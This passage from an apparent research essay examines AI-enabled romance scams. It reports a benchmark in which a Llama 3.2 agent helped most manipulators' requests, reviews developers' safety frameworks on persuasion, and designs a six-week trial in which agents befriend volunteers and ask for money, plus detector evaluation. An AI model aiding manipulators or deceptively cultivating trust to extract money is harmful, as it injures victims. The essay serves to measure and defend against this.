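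### Help for manipulators and their victims

In those tests, the model does the persuading itself, but in most documented scams a person does it and asks a model for help. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tests this second situation with 110 requests. Half come from someone who wants to manipulate another person, for example by making a false story sound more trustworthy. The other half come from possible victims, such as a person whose online contact keeps asking to move to a private app. A model should refuse the first group and help the second, so one that refuses everything would not score well.

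When tested, an agent running on Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, gave harmful help with 38 of the 55 manipulators' requests (69%) and with one of the victims' requests. Adding a general safety instruction reduced the manipulators' figure only from 38 to 33.

A filter that checked each answer before the user saw it reduced the number of harmful answers to zero. This was close to guaranteed, because the same AI judge supplied the filter's ratings and scored the results. A second judge also found no harmful answers after filtering. The paper appears to mislabel that judge's other figures. It gives a harmful rate of 36.4% for the manipulators' requests before filtering, but several percentages in the same rows give whole numbers of answers only if they cover all 110 requests. In that case, the second judge found 40 harmful answers before filtering, and the first judge found 39.

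When three annotators labelled 60 answers, pairs of them agreed 98% of the time on whether the model had refused, but only 81% of the time on whether it had given harmful help. Advice on keeping someone interested can be ordinary or sinister, depending on who is asking and why.

Tan and colleagues also tested 40 scenarios that included a short conversation history. The agent gave harmful help in six of the 20 manipulators' scenarios. The requests differed from those in the main set, so the lower rate doesn't show that longer conversations are safer. The benchmark can show whether a model would help a scam worker, but not how much that help would affect the victim.

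### What developers have promised to check

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets this level at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. An agent that ran thousands of ruinous scams might reach this level, though a single scam that ruined one person wouldn't be enough.

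The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It also recommends less security for a model at that level than for one that could automate AI research, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

The definition covers change "over the course of interactions", which could include a relationship that lasts for weeks, but the tests don't cover that long a period. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its human studies, the single-session studies by Akbulut and colleagues, as the foundation for how it tests models such as Gemini 3 Pro. A model that is bad at selling an investment in five messages could still be very good at keeping someone's trust for a month.

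The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Such investigations exposed the "Date Bait" and Poipet networks, but they can begin only after someone has started to misuse a model.

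Critics of the change included Zvi Mowshowitz, who pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even in the second tier, the risks that OpenAI studies but does not formally track. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter.

OpenAI still covers persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one likely reason, since companies that sign it commit to assessing harmful manipulation in their most capable models.

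Companies also cover persuasion in the safety reports they publish with new models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it as one of four areas of severe risk, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as one of three dangerous capabilities the company assesses. Because the tests agree so little, a score in such a report is hard to interpret unless the company also states what it asked the model to do, whether real people took part, how long the conversations lasted and how it counted refusals.

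### A trial that lasts six weeks

A better test could combine the basic design of the WhatsApp experiment with the outcome that Akbulut and colleagues measured. Researchers could recruit volunteers for a six-week study of online friendship and randomly pair a third of them with an agent, a third with a trained human and a third with each other. The last group would provide honest conversations for comparison. Each volunteer would have only one partner, so a more attentive agent could not make the human seem dull by comparison.

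The test agent should have everything that a capable criminal could give it, including memory, a schedule and the ability to message people first. Researchers should fix its design before the trial starts and test at least one open-weight model. They should publish the model's name and the agent's general abilities but keep the agent's instructions private, because scammers could use any that worked.

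Human partners who have worked in sales or fundraising would be a tougher comparison than the beginners in the WhatsApp experiment, especially with a bonus for each success. They should also be allowed to draft replies with a chatbot, because workers in the compounds do, and those are the workers a syndicate would be replacing with agents.

The trial needs many human partners with only a few volunteers each. If one partner is unusually charming, all of that person's volunteers are more likely to comply, so they provide less information than the same number of independent people. To make up for this, the researchers have to multiply the size of the group by

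1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of volunteers per partner and *r* measures how similar the results for one partner are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.05, ten volunteers per partner would require a group 45% larger, but three per partner would require only 10% more.

The agent and the human partners should ask for the same thing, for the same reason, on the same day. In the WhatsApp experiment, the agent and the human partners recommended different apps, and installing either one required almost nothing from participants.

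Researchers could give each volunteer $60 to keep, held in a study account. The partner would suggest a joint savings pot and ask the volunteer to put in $5 on day 20, $15 on day 30 and $40 on day 40. The amounts rise as they do in romance-baiting, and refusing becomes more attractive each time. The researchers would hold the deposits and return all of them at the end. They would tell every volunteer about the savings pots at the start, so that honest pairs sometimes discuss money too.

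The trial could show whether agents are more persuasive than people, but it couldn't show how many victims would lose their homes, because sixty dollars is very different from a person's life savings.

A short weekly questionnaire would show whether trust in the agent keeps growing, levels off or collapses in the fourth week. However, repeated questions about trust could make people suspicious. Half of the volunteers should therefore answer the questionnaire only at the end, to show whether the weekly questions affect the result. A larger trial could also vary the day of the agent's first request. If people agree as often on day 7 as on day 20, the extra 13 days of friendship did not make them more likely to agree.

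Volunteers should be able to stop replying to a partner without losing any pay. Otherwise, the pay would keep them in conversations that a real target would have dropped. The researchers should also count everyone they assigned to a partner in the results, including those who left, because a scammer gets no money from someone who stops answering.

**Noticing the deception.** Volunteers need a way to report at any time that something seems wrong, without being prompted to suspect it. At the end, the researchers should ask whether anything about the partner was odd, then ask how likely it is that the partner was an AI, and then reveal the truth. This order avoids giving volunteers a hint, which the WhatsApp experiment may have done. Asking the honest pairs the same questions would show how often people suspect a real person.

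The researchers should contact every volunteer again one week and three months after the debriefing. They would ask about distress, trust in other people and whether the volunteer misses the partner. This is mainly a check for harm, but it could also show whether knowing the truth is enough to end the attachment.

### How many people it needs

A new trial should be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size at the usual 0.05 threshold. For two independent groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

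*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two compliance rates and *p̄* is their average. For the WhatsApp experiment's rates of 46% and 18%, this gives about 43 people per group.

It would be unwise to plan for a gap that large, because small first studies often exaggerate an effect. If the true gap is half as big, with 32% for the agent and 18% for the human, each group needs about 150 people. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

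Dropout further raises the number of volunteers needed. If 31% withdrew, as in the WhatsApp experiment, the usual correction divides 43 by the share who stay, which gives 63. But if dropouts count as refusals, the compliance rates also fall, to about 32% and 12%, and the gap between them shrinks. The last column of the table allows for this smaller gap.

| Compliance with agent and human | People per group if nobody leaves | People per group if 31% leave and count as refusals |
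|---|---|---|
| 46% and 18% | 43 | 72 |
| 32% and 18% | 150 | 240 |
| 25% and 18% | 540 | 850 |

A six-week study would probably lose more volunteers than a one-week study. If 31% of the remaining volunteers left each week, about 11% would still be there after six weeks. Letting people ignore a partner but stay in the study would help, because the researchers could still record that those people didn't hand over any money.

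The human partners would be the main expense. At 15 minutes per volunteer per day, 240 volunteers would take up 2,520 hours of the partners' time over 42 days, without adjusting for volunteers who share a partner. That is a lot for a university department but not for a company that spends billions on training models. Several developers could share one group of human partners and compare all their agents with it.

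### Simulated targets or real people

Simulated targets avoid the cost and most of the ethical problems of studies with human participants. Researchers can run thousands of six-week conversations in a day or two, with no risk of emotional harm to participants. They can also simulate people who would be too vulnerable to recruit.

A weakness of simulated targets is that someone has to decide how easily they give in. The targets in *Cheap Date?* always complied, for example, so its results provide little evidence about persuasion. Even when a language model decides whether to give in, it may not react as a person would. In the study by Dementaviciute and colleagues, replacing the AI that played the target changed the ranking of the persuaders somewhat, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 between the old and new rankings on two tests. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used more manipulative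 tactics in machine-written dialogues than with real people, so an artificial target can also change how the persuader behaves.

Simulations are better suited to questions about the agent than to questions about the target. They can show whether an agent contradicts itself after 2,000 messages, whether it refuses to ask for money and which of ten designs is worth testing on people. Before the human trial, researchers should also run the same six weeks with simulated volunteers and publish the predicted compliance rates. If the predictions were close to the trial's results, later models might not need a full human trial. If they were far off, developers would know not to rely on simulations when deciding whether to release a model.

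### Is it acceptable to deceive people for weeks?

An ethics board accepted that the WhatsApp experiment was no riskier than everyday messaging, where people are never sure who they are talking to. Gressel and colleagues also argued that telling participants in advance would have ruined the experiment and that no method without deception could have replaced it. They screened out people in severe distress and banned links and calls. They also set up alerts for worrying words and rules for stopping a conversation, and nobody reported harm.

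That argument weakens as the weeks go by. In the companion study by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to an AI over four weeks even though they knew it was artificial. Someone who has confided in a friend for six weeks may grieve when the friend turns out not to exist. Telling participants sooner would be kinder, but it would end the experiment.

One compromise is to ask for consent to deception in general. Researchers could tell volunteers that some partners in the study are not who they claim to be, and that some may be computer programs, without saying which. The volunteers would be more watchful than a real target, so they would probably comply less with every kind of partner, and the trial would underestimate the danger. That seems acceptable because the volunteers would have agreed to take part, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment.

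For the same reason, the partners should offer friendship, not romance. People who are recently bereaved or severely lonely should not take part, even though scammers target them and excluding them would also make agents seem less dangerous than they are. An independent monitor should be able to read the conversations and end any of them. The researchers could begin with two weeks and extend the trial only if the three-month follow-up shows no lasting harm.

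The debriefing needs more than a message on a screen. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a quiz to make sure people understood what had been false. After six weeks, a person should also call each volunteer, return the money and explain that being deceived doesn't mean they were stupid. The human partners may also need support, since their job is to befriend people and then ask them for money under false pretences.

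We think a trial with general consent, small sums and an early stopping rule would be justified. Criminals are already running long cons on people who never agreed to anything, and a few hundred informed volunteers could show which agents are dangerous and which defences work. Hiding the possibility of deception from volunteers for six weeks would not be justified. Some people will think even the more limited trial asks too much of volunteers. Their best alternative is to study openly artificial agents for longer and accept not knowing how much a disguise adds to an agent's persuasiveness.

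### Testing detectors on the same conversations

The trial would also produce complete conversations, from the first message to the last request, with a record of who was deceiving whom, which detector research lacks. Researchers could replay each conversation to a detector one day at a time and note when the detector first flagged it. Before the test, the detector's developers must not see these conversations, and they should have to choose its settings.

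Suppose a volunteer agrees to all three requests and hands over $60. The value of a flag depends on when it comes.

| Day of the first flag | Already handed over | Most that a warning could still save |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $0 | $60 |
| 25 | $5 | $55 |
| 35 | $20 | $40 |
| 41 | $60 | $0 |

All four flags would count equally towards recall, so a useful report would also give the share of deceptive conversations flagged before the first request, the typical day of the first flag and the average amount of money handed over by then. Conversations that the detector missed should count as a total loss. To cover harms other than lost money, the report should also include the number of days of contact and the private information the volunteer gave away.

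A warning prevents a loss only if the person acts on it. In a later trial, the researchers could show real warnings to half the volunteers and compare how much money each half hands over. That would reveal whether someone who has spent a month with a new friend still listens to a warning about that friend.

The honest pairs would give a rough first estimate of the false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of *n* honest conversations, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A group of 150 volunteers makes 75 pairs, so even with no false alarms, the rate could be as high as 4%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest conversations with no false alarms. Only platforms have that many, so they would have to measure false positives on their own users, while the trial measured recall and timing.

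Researchers could use the same recordings to test detectors that look at account behaviour, if they save the time of every message, friend request and login. If a model provider agrees, they could also check whether its monitoring picks out the agent's account. Links between accounts are harder to study this way, because a university's test accounts share equipment for reasons unrelated to how criminals work.
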